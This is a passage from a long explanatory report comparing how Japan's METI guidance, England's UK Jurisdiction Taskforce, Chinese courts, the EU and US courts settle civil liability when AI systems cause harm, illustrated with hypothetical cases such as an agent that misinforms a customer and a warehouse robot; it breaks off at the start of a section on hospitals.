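# Who settles AI liability first: government guidance or the courts

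## The liability question and the bodies that can answer it

AI liability law determines who must compensate a person harmed by an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Most countries have no special rules for these cases, so lawyers start from older law on accidents, faulty goods and broken contracts. Countries differ over who should explain how that law applies. A ministry or an expert panel can do it in advance, the courts can do it once somebody sues, or a legislature can replace the older law with new rules.

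In a case from eastern China, a user asked a generative AI tool (software that composes text or images on request) about the requirements for applying to a college and got a wrong answer. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that such a service is not a "product". That ruled out the easiest kind of claim, which needs no proof of carelessness. The court published the ruling on 29 December 2025 as a "typical case" for others to learn from. Suppose the applicant had missed a deadline and lost a year. Should the company that runs the tool pay, or the firm that built the underlying model, or should the applicant, who could have checked with the college, bear the loss?

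### The rules a court starts from

Firms mostly settle liability between themselves by contract. Anyone who signs up for a chatbot usually accepts terms of use, which form a contract with the provider, the firm that supplies the system as a service. The provider may have its own contract with the developer, the firm that built the system. These contracts divide the risk in advance. One side may guarantee a level of accuracy, promise to cover the other's losses (an indemnity), or exclude liability altogether. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) gives the example of a retailer that loses millions in sales because its AI forecasting system badly underestimates Christmas demand for a best-selling product. Whether the retailer can recover the loss from the supplier depends largely on their contract.

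A contract governs only the people who agreed to it, so a passer-by knocked down by a delivery robot must rely on tort. The British Columbia Law Institute, a Canadian law reform body, describes tort as the law of redress for civil wrongs outside contract. Negligence, the tort that covers most accidents, is liability for failing to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* sets out the four things that a claimant in England must establish, and other common-law countries use much the same list. For the college applicant, they would be as follows.

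1. The provider owed the applicant a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards that person. Courts find such a duty readily where carelessness could injure somebody's body, and much less readily where the only loss is money or opportunity.
2. The provider breached the duty by falling below the standard of care, which is how careful the law requires a firm in its position to be. One wrong answer does not prove a breach. The court would ask what testing, warnings and corrections a reasonable provider would have had in place.
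3. The breach caused the loss. The usual test asks whether the loss would have happened anyway, "but for" the breach. An applicant whose grades were too low for the college would fail here.
4. The applicant suffered damage of a kind that a reasonable provider could have foreseen.

Product liability makes a producer pay for harm from a defective product. In most places it is a shorter route to compensation because liability is strict, meaning that the claimant need not prove carelessness. Torys' *Who is responsible when AI causes harm?* notes that in Canada it remains a matter of negligence. Even under strict liability, the claimant has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage.

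The difficulty is deciding whether AI counts as a "product". According to Clyde & Co, England's Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably covers a smart fridge with AI inside but not the same AI as standalone software. The Hangzhou court drew a similar line. The European Union (EU) has removed this distinction in its revised Product Liability Directive, which expressly treats software and AI systems as products. The college applicant would probably still get nothing under the directive, because it compensates injury, damaged property and lost data but not a missed opportunity.

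### Where AI strains them

A negligence claim requires a person who acted carelessly. In the Hangzhou case, no employee wrote the wrong answer or chose to send it. The model generated it, and might have answered the next user correctly. Employers are liable for their employees' wrongs under a rule called vicarious liability, but English law does not extend this rule to AI systems, as Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* explains. The rule passes on a wrong that some legal person has committed, and an AI system is not a legal person. The claimant therefore has to identify an earlier human decision that was careless, such as releasing the tool too early or leaving out a warning.

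Opacity makes that search harder, because even a model's own engineers often cannot say why it produced a particular sentence, and the applicant has no access to the model, the provider's settings or the logs. The claimant needs an explanation of the output to prove both that someone was careless and that the carelessness caused the loss. Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society, the professional body for solicitors in England and Wales, has asked for it to be made easier to prove cause and to settle who pays, according to CMS's *Who pays when AI causes harm?* (2026).

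The number of parties involved also complicates liability. Whittaker lists data providers, developers of foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build applications), application developers, hosting suppliers, users and, finally, the injured third party. Each supplier and user may take reasonable care and the combination may still fail. A&O Shearman describe application developers as the "squeezed middle". Their customers expect compensation, while the larger firms that supply the models may refuse to share the risk.

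Lawyers disagree about how much AI strains existing liability law. *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, an article in a Canadian law journal, describes the worry that harm from unintelligible and self-modifying systems will be "untraceable to tortious human agency". According to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026), the experts behind England's legal statement think these difficulties are no greater than those that earlier technologies brought, and that truly new questions are rare. The experts have the stronger argument in many present cases. For example, a doctor who follows an AI diagnosis without looking at the scan is careless by ordinary standards. The Hangzhou case fits their view less well, since the only person who could have caught the error was the one it misled.

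### Answers in advance and answers afterwards

Administrative guidance is a non-binding document in which a ministry or agency explains how it reads existing law. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) announced such a document in its *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026). One reason it gave was that there were too few court decisions to show how liability law would treat opaque and autonomous systems. Firms cited this uncertainty when they held back from introducing or developing AI.

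A legal statement is a non-binding expert forecast of how courts would apply existing law. England's comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by the Master of the Rolls, the country's senior civil judge. Whittaker, who advised on it, stresses that it is neither legal advice nor a proposal for reform. Formally, a ministry's guidance gives its own reading of the law, while a panel's legal statement predicts what courts will do. The difference is smaller in practice, because METI based its guidance on the discussions of a study group of legal and technical experts led by a law professor.

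Case law is the law as stated in court judgments, which later courts follow or give weight to. Courts make it only after harm has occurred, and only if somebody sues and the parties do not settle. How strongly it binds later courts depends on the country's legal system. In common-law countries, such as England, Australia and the United States, judges may develop the law as they decide cases, and a higher court's ruling binds the courts below it. A jury's verdict or a trial judge's decision settles its own dispute but binds no other court. In civil-law countries, including Japan and most EU members, judges in principle apply a code written by the legislature, and one earlier judgment does not formally bind the next court. *Towards the Rule of Law*, a study of judicial lawmaking in China, draws the same contrast between Australian and Chinese judges. The difference is smaller in practice, because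 a settled line of rulings from a country's highest court carries great weight in either system. This would explain why METI complains about missing precedents even though Japan is a civil-law country.

Guidance and legal statements are not binding, but they can change who pays. Lawyers are usually the first to act on them. In response to the English statement, A&O Shearman advised firms that run chatbots to disclose that AI wrote the output and that it may contain mistakes, and to decide how people will review it. Clients who take such advice rewrite their websites and contracts. Clyde & Co expect clauses on training data, testing and human oversight to become more important. Once two firms have agreed in a contract how to divide a risk, that agreement generally binds them, however a court later treats the guidance that inspired it.

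Judges may also adopt the taskforce's reasoning, as English judges did with its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*. Guidance can also affect the standard of care indirectly, because courts look at industry practice and professional guidance to decide what a careful firm would have done. In *AI and liability* (2026), Mishcon de Reya expects courts to draw on the AI guidance that surveyors and other professions have already issued. If a ministry or a professional body tells firms to keep logs, and most firms do, a firm without logs will start to look careless. Neither effect is guaranteed. The taskforce itself warned readers not to rely on its statement for any particular situation, as Mills & Reeve point out, and a judge who finds the reasoning weak can ignore it.

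### Who has spoken first

The United States has no nationwide tort standard for the AI industry, and courts there generally apply state doctrines case by case, according to Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*. "First" is also hard to define in China. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) reports that the Beijing Internet Court ruled on an AI copy of a person's voice in April 2024, more than two years before the country's top court addressed AI disputes as a group.

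| Jurisdiction | Who spoke first on AI liability | When | Form and force | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | METI, with an expert study group | 9 April 2026 | Administrative guidance; binds no court | METI |
| England and Wales | UK Jurisdiction Taskforce | Draft in January 2026, final text in July 2026 | Legal statement; binds no court, but likely to persuade | Mishcon de Reya |
| United States | State courts, one case at a time | No single date | Case law; appeal rulings bind lower courts in the same state | Zhao |
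| European Union | EU legislators | Directive adopted in October 2024, for products sold after 9 December 2026 | Legislation; member states must write it into national law | Clyde & Co |
| China | Single trial courts, then the Supreme People's Court | April 2024, then 7 September 2026 | Judgments on single disputes, then non-binding "opinions" that carry great weight | Xinhua |

The EU's record is mixed, since its institutions also drafted a separate AI Liability Directive and then dropped it.

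### China's power to bind in advance

China's Supreme People's Court can issue general rules on how to apply a statute before any case reaches it, a power that top courts elsewhere ordinarily lack. These rules, called judicial interpretations, bind every court in the country. According to China Justice Observer's *Knowing Judicial Interpretation in China* (2020), the court's research office collects requests for interpretations, its trial divisions draft them, the national legislature gives an opinion, and the court's adjudication committee votes. A judge who bases a decision on an interpretation must cite it in the judgment. An interpretation on AI liability would combine the early timing of Japan's guidance with much of the force of a statute.

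The court has not used this power for AI harm in general. On 7 September 2026 it instead issued a set of 24 "Opinions" on AI disputes. China Justice Observer's *Provisions on Judicial Interpretation Work*, which summarises the court's own rules, lists five forms that an interpretation may take, and "opinions" are not among them. Zhao therefore classes the text as a judicial policy document, which guides courts in applying existing law but does not create new law.

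The court deliberately chose a policy document over a judicial interpretation, according to *The Evolving Relationship Between the National People's Congress* (2026) on the Supreme People's Court Monitor, a blog about the court's work. Interpretations are meant to last and take a long time to draft, so a policy document was better suited to a fast-moving subject. The drafters consulted courts, ministries, industry and selected scholars, but not the general public. They left out questions on which they could not agree, including whether AI output can have copyright. People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), an article on the drafting, explains that AI is at an early stage and that the courts have too little experience with it. The court plans to cover the gaps with reference cases and answers to judges' questions until conditions are right for firmer rules.

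The Opinions are fairly definite on liability. Their text, published in the Supreme People's Court's announcement *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), makes fault the general rule unless a statute provides otherwise. Judges are to weigh how autonomous and transparent the system was, what its developer and provider did to prevent harm, and how far the user could foresee and control it. A provider whose system generates content that harms someone's reputation or privacy becomes liable if it fails to act promptly after proper notice. The legal scholar Sun Haoliang writes in Legal Daily's *规则转译* (2026) that self-driving cars and other physical AI products stay under product liability, whereas generative AI mainly produces information and does not injure anyone directly. The college applicant would therefore have to prove fault, as the Hangzhou court's ruling had already indicated.

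Lower courts will probably follow all this. China Justice Observer's *Knowing Judicial Documents in China* (2020) calls such texts non-binding but highly persuasive. Its example is a set of conference minutes that the top court issued in 2019, which judges could not cite as authority but could use in their reasoning, and which lawyers rushed to study. The AI Opinions, which are also non-binding, contain no separate article on a provider that ignores obvious infringement before anyone complains. The drafters addressed the point in a published commentary instead, and People's Court Daily reports that the adjudication committee said courts may hold such a provider liable under the Civil Code. Careful Chinese lawyers therefore have to read the commentary as well as the Opinions.

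These choices correspond to three positions. People who want guidance first argue that neither firms nor injured people should have to wait through years of lawsuits to learn where they stand. Those who want courts first reply that judges work from real facts and evidence that both sides have tested, and that a later court can correct the rule. The third camp wants legislation first because any reading of existing law leaves that law's gaps in place, which they think only a legislature can close properly, as the EU's did when it declared software a product.

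The three camps disagree on four questions. Does early guidance make outcomes more predictable? Which route can keep up as AI systems grow more capable? Which route gives an injured person a fair chance when the firms hold most of the evidence? Can guidance or lawsuits reduce frontier AI risk, meaning severe harm from the most capable models, such as large cyberattacks, mass-casualty misuse or AI agents acting outside their developers' control?

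## Japan: a ministry interprets liability law in advance

Japan is the only jurisdiction in the table above where a ministry interpreted liability law for AI before the courts did, and the government's wider AI policy gave it a reason to. Japan deals with AI risk through existing law and voluntary guidelines, and considers new legislation only where it cannot count on businesses to act by themselves. As METI notes, this gives the ordinary rules of civil liability a key role when AI causes damage. The government therefore has a strong interest in knowing what those rules require.

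### The case for not waiting

METI found no Japanese judgment that directly settles how to assess carelessness when a system acts without a human decision. Courts will eventually answer the question, but METI says that "it generally takes a long time" for precedents to establish an interpretation. Meanwhile firms hold back, and the delay hurts victims as well. When METI set up the study group behind the guidance, it said it wanted to give victims, company staff and judges a guide to the issues, so that compensation would come sooner after an accident.

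METI accepts that tort cases depend on their facts, but argues that the same rules and value judgments often decide cases of the same type. If so, lawyers can analyze an invented warehouse accident before a real one happens and learn something that will apply to the real one. Firms that never go to court can also use the analysis, because tort law sets the default division of losses from which they can negotiate a contract.

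The claim that legal uncertainty makes firms hesitate is the weakest part of the argument. METI supports it with opinions, some expressed at government meetings, rather than with a survey or a count of abandoned projects. Firms may also hold back because they know the liability rules and dislike them. A warehouse company that knew it would have to pay for every robot collision might buy fewer robots. Guidance reduces only the hesitation caused by uncertainty, unless the ministry also favours interpretations that encourage adoption.

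### How METI produced the guidance

Tadashi Otsuka, a law professor at Waseda University in Tokyo, chaired the ten-member study group. The other members were five law professors, two practising lawyers and two academics at the University of Tokyo, one of them a professor of engineering. The Ministry of Justice, the Consumer Affairs Agency, the bar federation, the insurers' association and a deep-learning association sent observers.

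At the first meeting, on 19 August 2025, the members argued over what to call the document. Officials had suggested *junsoku*, a word lawyers often use for norms that a court should apply. The minutes, METI's *第１回 AI利活用における民事責任の在り方に関する研究会 議事要旨* (2025), record one comment that this went too far, since the group meant to apply existing concepts such as negligence without changing them. Another comment was that the document's status needed care because the courts have the last word. METI eventually chose *tebiki*, a handbook or guide.

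The members also debated how much checking the law should demand. The first sketch separated AI that assists a person from AI that makes the final decision. One member warned that a duty to recheck every result strictly could slow the spread of image-recognition systems that already match or beat people in a narrow field. There was also a call to shield developers whose systems reach a set level of performance, because they might otherwise be discouraged. According to the minutes, however, there is a strong view among civil-law scholars that professionals such as lawyers must make the final judgment themselves. Otsuka summed up by saying that relying on AI would not easily reduce a professional's duty, but that the group should look at finer categories in which it might.

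The group discussed a draft at its fourth meeting, on 14 January 2026. METI's *第４回 AI利活用における民事責任の在り方に関する研究会 議事要旨* (2026) shows support for two classes but unease about the name of the second, "judgment-respecting" AI, because readers might think they had a duty to respect the AI's decisions. The final name in METI's Japanese text is 依拠／代替型, which describes AI that people rely on or that takes their place. The provisional English translation renders the first half as "dependable", which wrongly sounds like praise for the system. METI took public comments for about a month, revised the draft and published Version 1.0 on 9 April 2026.

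### Sorting AI into two classes

The guidance deals mainly with harm to third parties, meaning people other than the firms that develop, supply or use the AI. METI's *AI利活用における民事責任の解釈適用に関する手引き 概要資料* (2026), a set of overview slides, therefore focuses on tort, including both negligence and product liability.

Under Article 709 of Japan's Civil Code, a person is negligent if they could have foreseen the damage and breached a duty to avoid it. The required level of care depends on the size of the risk, the importance of the interest at stake, and what a reasonable person in that occupation would do. Courts have traditionally applied these tests to a person's decision, so the tests are hard to apply when no person made the decision, as in the Hangzhou case.

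METI keeps the traditional method for assistive AI, where a person makes the final judgment, but changes the object of the inquiry for substitutive AI, which replaces all or part of that judgment. These questions distinguish the two types.

1. Does anything rule out leaving the decision to the AI? A delivery-route planner works from maps and schedules and cannot see the road, so the driver still has to judge whether it is safe. The Attorneys Act reserves paid legal services for lawyers, so a lawyer has to make the final judgment on a legal AI's analysis. An image generator may produce a picture that infringes somebody's rights, which a person needs to check. In all three situations the AI is assistive.
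2. Is it necessary to leave the decision to the AI? The AI must bring benefits that would be hard to obtain with a person involved, for example because there are too many items for staff to handle or because the work has to happen when nobody is available.
3. Is the AI accurate and safe enough? The main yardstick is the work of a reasonable person doing the same job. An AI that equals or exceeds it will normally pass.
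4. Does the supplier provide the AI as a substitute for human judgment? An accurate system that its supplier offers only as an aid remains assistive.

An AI that fails any of the last three questions is assistive by default. METI thinks most AI is currently in this class.

The third question will probably cause the most argument, because METI sets no numerical threshold. METI counts compliance with safety regulation and widespread use in the system's favour. It judges the whole process, not just the model, so an AI that struggles with some items can still pass if the firm sends those items to people and the combined result is as good as human work. The standard will rise over time, because once highly reliable systems are common, courts may compare a weaker system with them instead of with a person. If a system cannot be compared with human work, METI would weigh efficiency gains against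 risk, unless a failure could seriously harm life or health.

METI's examples for the necessity question concern volume and timing, so a firm whose AI has no advantage over staff except lower cost cannot be sure of the answer.

### From checking each output to running a sound process

A business that uses assistive AI owes the same care as it would without AI. In one hypothetical case, a lawyer asks a legal chatbot to assess a client's dispute, and its analysis cites several precedents that do not exist. The lawyer trusts the analysis, rules out a settlement and loses. METI thinks it unlikely that the lawyer would escape liability, because any lawyer has to confirm that a precedent is real. A member of the study group was less sure that this will always be fair. Research suggests that people pay less attention when they work alongside advanced AI, and a professional may reasonably miss an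 error that the system rarely makes. METI notes the point for further discussion but keeps the ordinary rule.

Some outputs are hard to check. An employee who picks an AI-generated face for an advertisement cannot compare it with every entertainer in Japan. In such cases the duty may shift towards collecting information and taking precautions beforehand. Even so, Shirane and Yasuda (2026), in *経済産業省による「AI利活用における民事責任の解釈適用に関する手引き」の公表*, a commentary for the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, conclude from METI's example that a clothing company would probably be negligent if its main advertisement closely resembled a nationally known entertainer, even if nobody at the company had noticed.

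For substitutive AI, METI draws on cases about cash machines. In 1993 the Supreme Court considered an unauthorised withdrawal made with a genuine card and the correct PIN. It upheld a contract term that freed the bank from liability unless there were special circumstances, such as poor management of PINs. Cards then carried the PIN in coded form on the magnetic stripe, and a person with some computer skill could read it with shop-bought equipment, but the court did not think this weakness serious enough to defeat the term. In 2003 the court added that a bank is free of negligence only if it took care in installing and managing the whole withdrawal system to prevent unauthorised withdrawals as far as possible.

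METI infers that when a reasonably secure system works without human judgment, a court should examine how the firm set it up and ran it. A firm that uses substitutive AI therefore has two duties. First, it must build a suitable process around the AI, which includes choosing work that suits automation and a good enough system, and deciding where people should step in. Second, it must operate that process with care, for example by checking whether the AI's accuracy has fallen after an update. A firm that does both has no further duty to find and correct every wrong output.

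METI acknowledges that the cash-machine cases were not tort cases. They concerned a Civil Code rule on paying the wrong person. A cash machine also performs a fixed check, and the bank knows in advance which failure to guard against, the use of a stolen card with its PIN. An AI system's possible failures are much harder to list. The depositors had also accepted the bank's terms, while a third party harmed by an AI system has not agreed to any terms.

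METI uses the example of an X-ray inspection service to show what the change of duty means for a victim. The service uses AI to screen bags for foreign objects and sends doubtful images to human reviewers, which makes it faster and more accurate than people working alone. In a rare error, the AI misses a cutter knife blade, which injures a customer. The inspection firm is probably not negligent if it set a sensible threshold for human review, used experienced reviewers, monitored the model and trained it further on its errors. The customer can still seek compensation from the bag's manufacturer, because METI regards a stray blade as a manufacturing defect and product liability does not require negligence. If the AI had made the mistake in a service with no physical product, the customer would not have this claim.

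### What developers owe, and the Fukushima judgment

METI gives two reasons why a developer or provider of assistive AI seldom has to pay damages to a third party. The user is supposed to catch the AI's mistakes, and Japanese tort doctrine has generally treated another person's decision as breaking the causal link between the first act and the harm.

The main judgment METI cites in support concerns a car-navigation system. A driver followed the suggested route onto a narrow road where trees had grown into the carriageway, and the car was scratched. The driver sued the manufacturers in tort and product liability. The Fukushima District Court rejected the claim on 4 December 2018, reasoning that no navigation system could supply accurate, live information on the condition of every road in the country, and that the driver on the spot was best placed to judge safety. Both the screen and the manual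 carried instructions to follow actual road conditions. The official map also showed the road as one for light vehicles, so the system had not sent the driver down a road that no vehicle could use. The court concluded that the driver should have relied on their own judgment and that the route guidance had not caused the scratches.

METI applies the same reasoning to a haulage company whose driver follows an AI-planned route onto a road too narrow for the lorry. The lorry runs off the road and damages a customer's goods. The driver is probably at fault, and the haulage company has to pay as the employer. The AI firm is unlikely to owe anything, because it had explained that drivers must check the road themselves.

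According to METI's minutes, one comment at the first meeting was that the analogy is imperfect. In the Fukushima case, the claimant was the person who had ignored the warnings. In the haulage case, the claimant is a customer who never saw any warnings and could not refuse the route. The result still seems right on those facts, because the customer can claim against the haulage company, whose driver could see the road. However, a single trial court's ruling on a scratched car is weak authority.

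In METI's interpretation, a supplier's liability depends mostly on its explanations and warnings, and METI also cites judgments against suppliers. In 2002 the Tokyo High Court held the manufacturer of a blood pump for heart-lung machines liable for failing to explain important information. In 2001 the Supreme Court held a company that leased out karaoke equipment liable because it had not checked that its customer had a copyright licence or had applied for one. From these cases METI derives duties to explain the AI's limits, proper use and main risks, and to build in safeguards where users cannot easily foresee or control the danger. An image-generator company faces little risk from an accidental likeness, but according to Shirane and Yasuda, its risk grows if particular prompts reliably produce a celebrity's face and it keeps supplying the service after complaints.

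Developers of substitutive AI owe the same two kinds of care at a higher level. Because nobody will be checking each output, they have to improve accuracy as far as reasonably feasible, plan for the errors that remain and keep the system up to date. They also have to tell the business user where people should stay involved. Classifying a system as substitutive therefore moves part of the burden from the user to the developer.

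### Credit for following the AI Guidelines for Business

In both classes, firms still have to work out what reasonable care means in practice. METI refers them to the AI Guidelines for Business, a voluntary code that METI and the communications ministry first published in April 2024 and revised as Version 1.2 in March 2026. The code sets out principles such as safety, fairness and transparency. It recommends that firms analyse the risks of their own uses of AI, design controls and keep revising those controls as problems appear.

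Compliance can help a firm at both stages of the negligence inquiry. If the firm analysed the risks as the code recommends and an unusual danger emerged anyway, its analysis is evidence that it could not have foreseen the danger. If it foresaw a risk and took practical, proportionate measures, it is less likely to have breached its duty to avoid harm. METI treats certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, in a similar way. A business user can cite in its defence that it checked its supplier's certification, obtained the supplier's test results and confirmed that the system suits its own work.

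According to METI, neither complying with the code nor departing from it settles negligence by itself, because the code is meant to encourage voluntary effort, does not require firms to adopt every measure, and does not list everything a given situation may require. A court could find that an inspection firm had complied fully but set its threshold for human review carelessly, or that a firm that had never read the code had been careful enough.

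Even so, this is probably the most practical part of the guidance, because a firm can document compliance before an accident but cannot know in advance how a judge will classify its system.

### An agent gives a customer the wrong answer

Hypothetical case 7 concerns an AI agent, a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. A company that sells online courses uses an agent developed by another firm for most of its customer support. The agent can consult the company's manuals and product information and search the internet. A customer asks whether a course qualifies for a public subsidy on tuition fees. The company's records class the course as ineligible, but the agent finds web pages suggesting that the subsidy applies widely. It tells the customer that the course is eligible and encourages them to consider buying it. The customer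 enrols and later learns that the course is ineligible.

A company that misdescribes what it sells may commit a tort by breaching its duty to explain the transaction properly. METI cites a 2003 judgment of the Otsu District Court that recognised such a duty in a similar case. The dispute is then about whether the company, the developer or both were careless, which METI analyses separately for each class.

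If the agent is substitutive, the necessity question favours the company, because the agent cut waiting times sharply and gave customers more specific answers at night and on holidays, which staff could hardly have matched. Accuracy is harder to establish, because the whole support process, including any handover to people, has to perform at least as well as a reasonable person doing the same work. That standard is demanding here, since consumers need protection on points that matter to a purchase. METI would want to know whether the designers meant the system to answer subsidy questions accurately and, if so, what unusual chain of events produced the error. If the agent could not answer such questions reliably, the company should perhaps have routed them to a human.

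If the agent passes, the court would examine the company's choice of system and its arrangements for human involvement. It would also ask whether the company used wrong answers to make improvements and told customers that an AI was replying and might be mistaken. METI thinks clear advance notice of this may be an important factor. A company that took reasonably practicable measures is less likely to be negligent, even if the answer was wrong. The developer would have to show that it designed the agent to handle outside information and tools properly, and that it advised the company where people should step in.

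If the agent's answers are not accurate enough, it is assistive, and the company should have used it only to help its staff. An employee who passed on a wrong answer about the subsidy may have breached a duty of care, which would make the company liable as the employer. The company may also be at fault for having too few people to check the agent's answers. The developer's main obligation is to explain the agent's functions, uses and risks, including the risks of drawing on outside sources. The developer may also have to add safeguards if the agent tends to behave unexpectedly in ways the company cannot manage.

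METI does not say who would win, but the facts look bad for the company. Its own records contained the right answer, and the process let a general web page override them on a question that decided the sale. The company would struggle to show that this matched the work of a competent employee. If the agent is assistive, it is also a problem that nobody checked the reply before it reached the customer.

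The method also has a weakness in cases like this one, where the classification may reflect the judge's conclusion more than it helps the judge reach it. The accuracy question and the later question about building the process depend on much the same evidence. A court that thinks the support system was good enough will tend to classify the agent as substitutive and then find no negligence, and a court that thinks it was poor will tend to do the reverse.

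### The warehouse robot and product liability

Japan's Product Liability Act covers only movable goods, so it applies to a machine with AI inside but not to AI software on its own. A product is defective under the Act if it lacks the safety it should normally have.

METI's example is a cart-like robot that carries loads around a warehouse. It weighs 300 kg, can carry another 500 kg and moves at up to 1.2 metres per second, about walking pace. METI considers that the robot's navigation as a whole may qualify as substitutive, because it allows work that people could hardly do, such as running the warehouse late at night with minimal staff. The robot can also be at least as safe as a forklift with a human driver, within the limits that the warehouse operator sets after a risk assessment.

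METI takes two possible tests of how safe such a robot "should normally" be from the debate on self-driving cars. Under the first, a robot is safe if it causes fewer accidents per hour than human-operated machines. Under the second, it falls short if a competent forklift driver would have avoided the accident. Neither test is conclusive, because few warehouses have used these robots long enough to supply good statistics and robots differ from forklifts. METI uses both as evidence but puts most weight on whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the accident. It also considers that the warehouse operator controls the site and helped choose the specifications.

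| What went wrong | Likely result on METI's reading |
|---|---|
| A software bug made the robot underestimate its stopping distance, and it hit a worker | The manufacturer is probably liable for a design defect. The operator could hardly have guarded against the bug. |
| The operator neglected to clean the sensors despite clear instructions, so the robot braked late | A defect is unlikely if the robot had a reasonable safeguard, such as a warning of reduced sensitivity. The operator may have breached its duty to keep employees safe. |
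| The camera AI did not recognise a worker carrying a stepladder sideways, who then stepped suddenly into the robot's path | A defect is unlikely, because the separate emergency stop worked as designed. The operator may be at fault for not pausing the robots during an unusual repair. |
| The stopping-distance bug arrived in an update after delivery | The worker can sue the manufacturer for negligence. The study group split on product liability. |
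| A language model in the robot blamed a battery alarm on a faulty sensor and recommended disabling the safeguard, and the battery caught fire | If the AI is substitutive, a defect is likely, because an ordinary technician would not have given that advice. If it is assistive, proper warnings may protect the manufacturer, but letting workers disable the safeguard may itself be a design defect. |

The split over updates arose because the Act assesses a defect at the time of delivery. On one view, a later update counts only if the product already needed fixing when the manufacturer delivered it. On the other, a product that depends on updates is in effect delivered again each time the manufacturer changes how it behaves. METI presents both views without choosing, though it notes a growing need to read "delivery" flexibly.

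In both the battery fire and the course subsidy cases, a language model gives confident advice that turns out to be wrong. The warehouse operator can claim under product liability law because the advice appeared on the robot's touchscreen and formed part of the robot's functions, and METI thinks this holds even if the model runs on a remote server. The student who bought the course has to prove negligence, because nobody sold them a movable thing. This difference comes from existing law, so guidance that only interprets that law cannot remove it.

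### Reservations and criticism

METI says that the courts make the final decision in each case, and that "there is no guarantee" they will adopt its views unchanged. It presents the guidance as material for further discussion that may eventually help in making new rules. It may revise the guidance if technology or the law changes, and it warns that its conclusions may not hold for real systems that work differently from the invented ones.

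Shirane and Yasuda point out that the guidance does not cover cases where the developer and the provider are separate firms, or cases that involve open-source AI. In their view, agents that automate complex work do not fit neatly into either class and will need case-by-case analysis. How much care the law demands of each party will become clear only as judgments accumulate. This is a considerable concession to those who want courts to go first, since METI acted because judgments were accumulating slowly.

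They nevertheless find the guidance useful as a statement of basic principles, because firms will face more complicated cases while waiting for the courts. They advise firms to monitor AI systems continuously after installation, set internal rules, prepare to correct problems quickly and settle the roles of outside contractors. Most of this advice would be sensible under either class, and also if a court rejected METI's scheme.

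A judge could accept that assistive and substitutive AI differ but doubt that cash machines are a good model for a system that talks to customers. The judge might then hold the course company liable for the wrong answer, however well it had organised its support. A company that had followed METI's reading could show the court its records and reasons, but could not plead the guidance as a defence.

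## England: an expert panel predicts what the courts would say

England has taken a middle position. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, the panel behind its legal statement, thinks the common law can already deal with harm from AI without a new liability regime, but that firms should not have to wait for judgments to learn what that law requires. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the judge who chairs the taskforce, offered the statement as a source of certainty "in an area where few cases have yet reached the courts", Legal IT Insider reported.

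These two beliefs are in slight tension. If established principles answer most questions, a competent lawyer could find the answers without a text that Slaughter and May says is 130 pages long. The taskforce replies that firms can be unsure about law that specialists find fairly clear. It wrote of "genuine market uncertainty", a phrase that appears in Wiggin's *Liability for AI Harms*, and worried that doubt about legal risk may slow the adoption of AI, according to Bristows' *Can AI be sued?*. METI gave much the same reason in Japan. The same objection applies here, that some firms may understand the rules and simply dislike them.

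### Nineteen months of drafting

Whittaker recounts that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce set up a subcommittee on AI harm in December 2024. Six barristers, including Lavy and Munden, wrote the text in consultation with eight other experts, three of them professors. The taskforce published a draft in mid-January 2026. It held an online event on 27 January and took written comments until 13 February, according to its consultation page, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The final text came out on 7 July 2026, about 19 months after the subcommittee was set up, whereas Japan's study group went from first meeting to finished guidance in under eight months.

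The authors could describe the law but not improve it, so where existing law treats an injured person harshly, they could only report it.

They also narrowed the subject. They covered harm that nobody set out to cause, and they left out the following areas:

- competition claims and the economic torts, which are wrongs against a person's business or trade
- intellectual property
- data protection
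- the use of AI by public authorities
- the legal issues that arise when AI systems form contracts

Someone wrongly refused a benefit by a council's algorithm will therefore find nothing about suing the council. The data protection gap probably affects more people. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers, whose members act for injured people, accepted in its response to the consultation, *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), that data protection was out of scope, but pointed out that chatbots and professionals' AI tools routinely process personal data and so create data protection duties.

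### A definition built on autonomy

The taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous", meaning that it can produce outputs that nobody determined or programmed in advance. This causes three difficulties: the link between input and output is unpredictable, the reasoning in between is opaque, and the user has limited control over the result. According to Bristows, the taskforce considered defining AI by its ability to adapt, but decided that autonomy already raised any legal problem that adaptability would cause.

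The panel defines AI by its autonomy but finds that autonomy often makes no legal difference. In many cases, the panel treats AI as a tool of whoever controls it. A radiologist, for example, owes a patient the same duty of care whether reading a scan by eye or with software.

### Contract first, negligence second

The taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between firms that build, supply and use AI. If a developer warrants that its system will reach a certain accuracy and the system falls short, the developer is in breach however careful it was. Contracts differ too much for general predictions, so the taskforce concentrated on people who have no contract to rely on. Their main route to compensation is a negligence claim. If nobody was careless and no defective physical product was involved, the loss generally "lies where it falls", so the victim bears it.

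To claim for purely financial loss in negligence, a claimant must show a special relationship in which the defendant took on responsibility towards them. According to Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), negligence claims over AI will in practice mostly concern professionals' work or statements made by AI.

English courts have not yet decided whether a chatbot can make a statement on a company's behalf. The taskforce notes a Canadian ruling that held an airline liable for its website chatbot's false statements, and expects an English court to reach a similar result when a business presents a chatbot as its authorised voice. METI's course seller, whose agent misinformed a customer about a subsidy, would probably count as such a business. A company that merely passes on output labelled as AI-generated probably takes no responsibility for its accuracy,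 so the Hangzhou college applicant would have a weaker claim. According to Slaughter and May, the taskforce would look for carelessness in the decisions that allowed the false statement, such as those on design and testing.

### Why a hospital cannot blame its supplier

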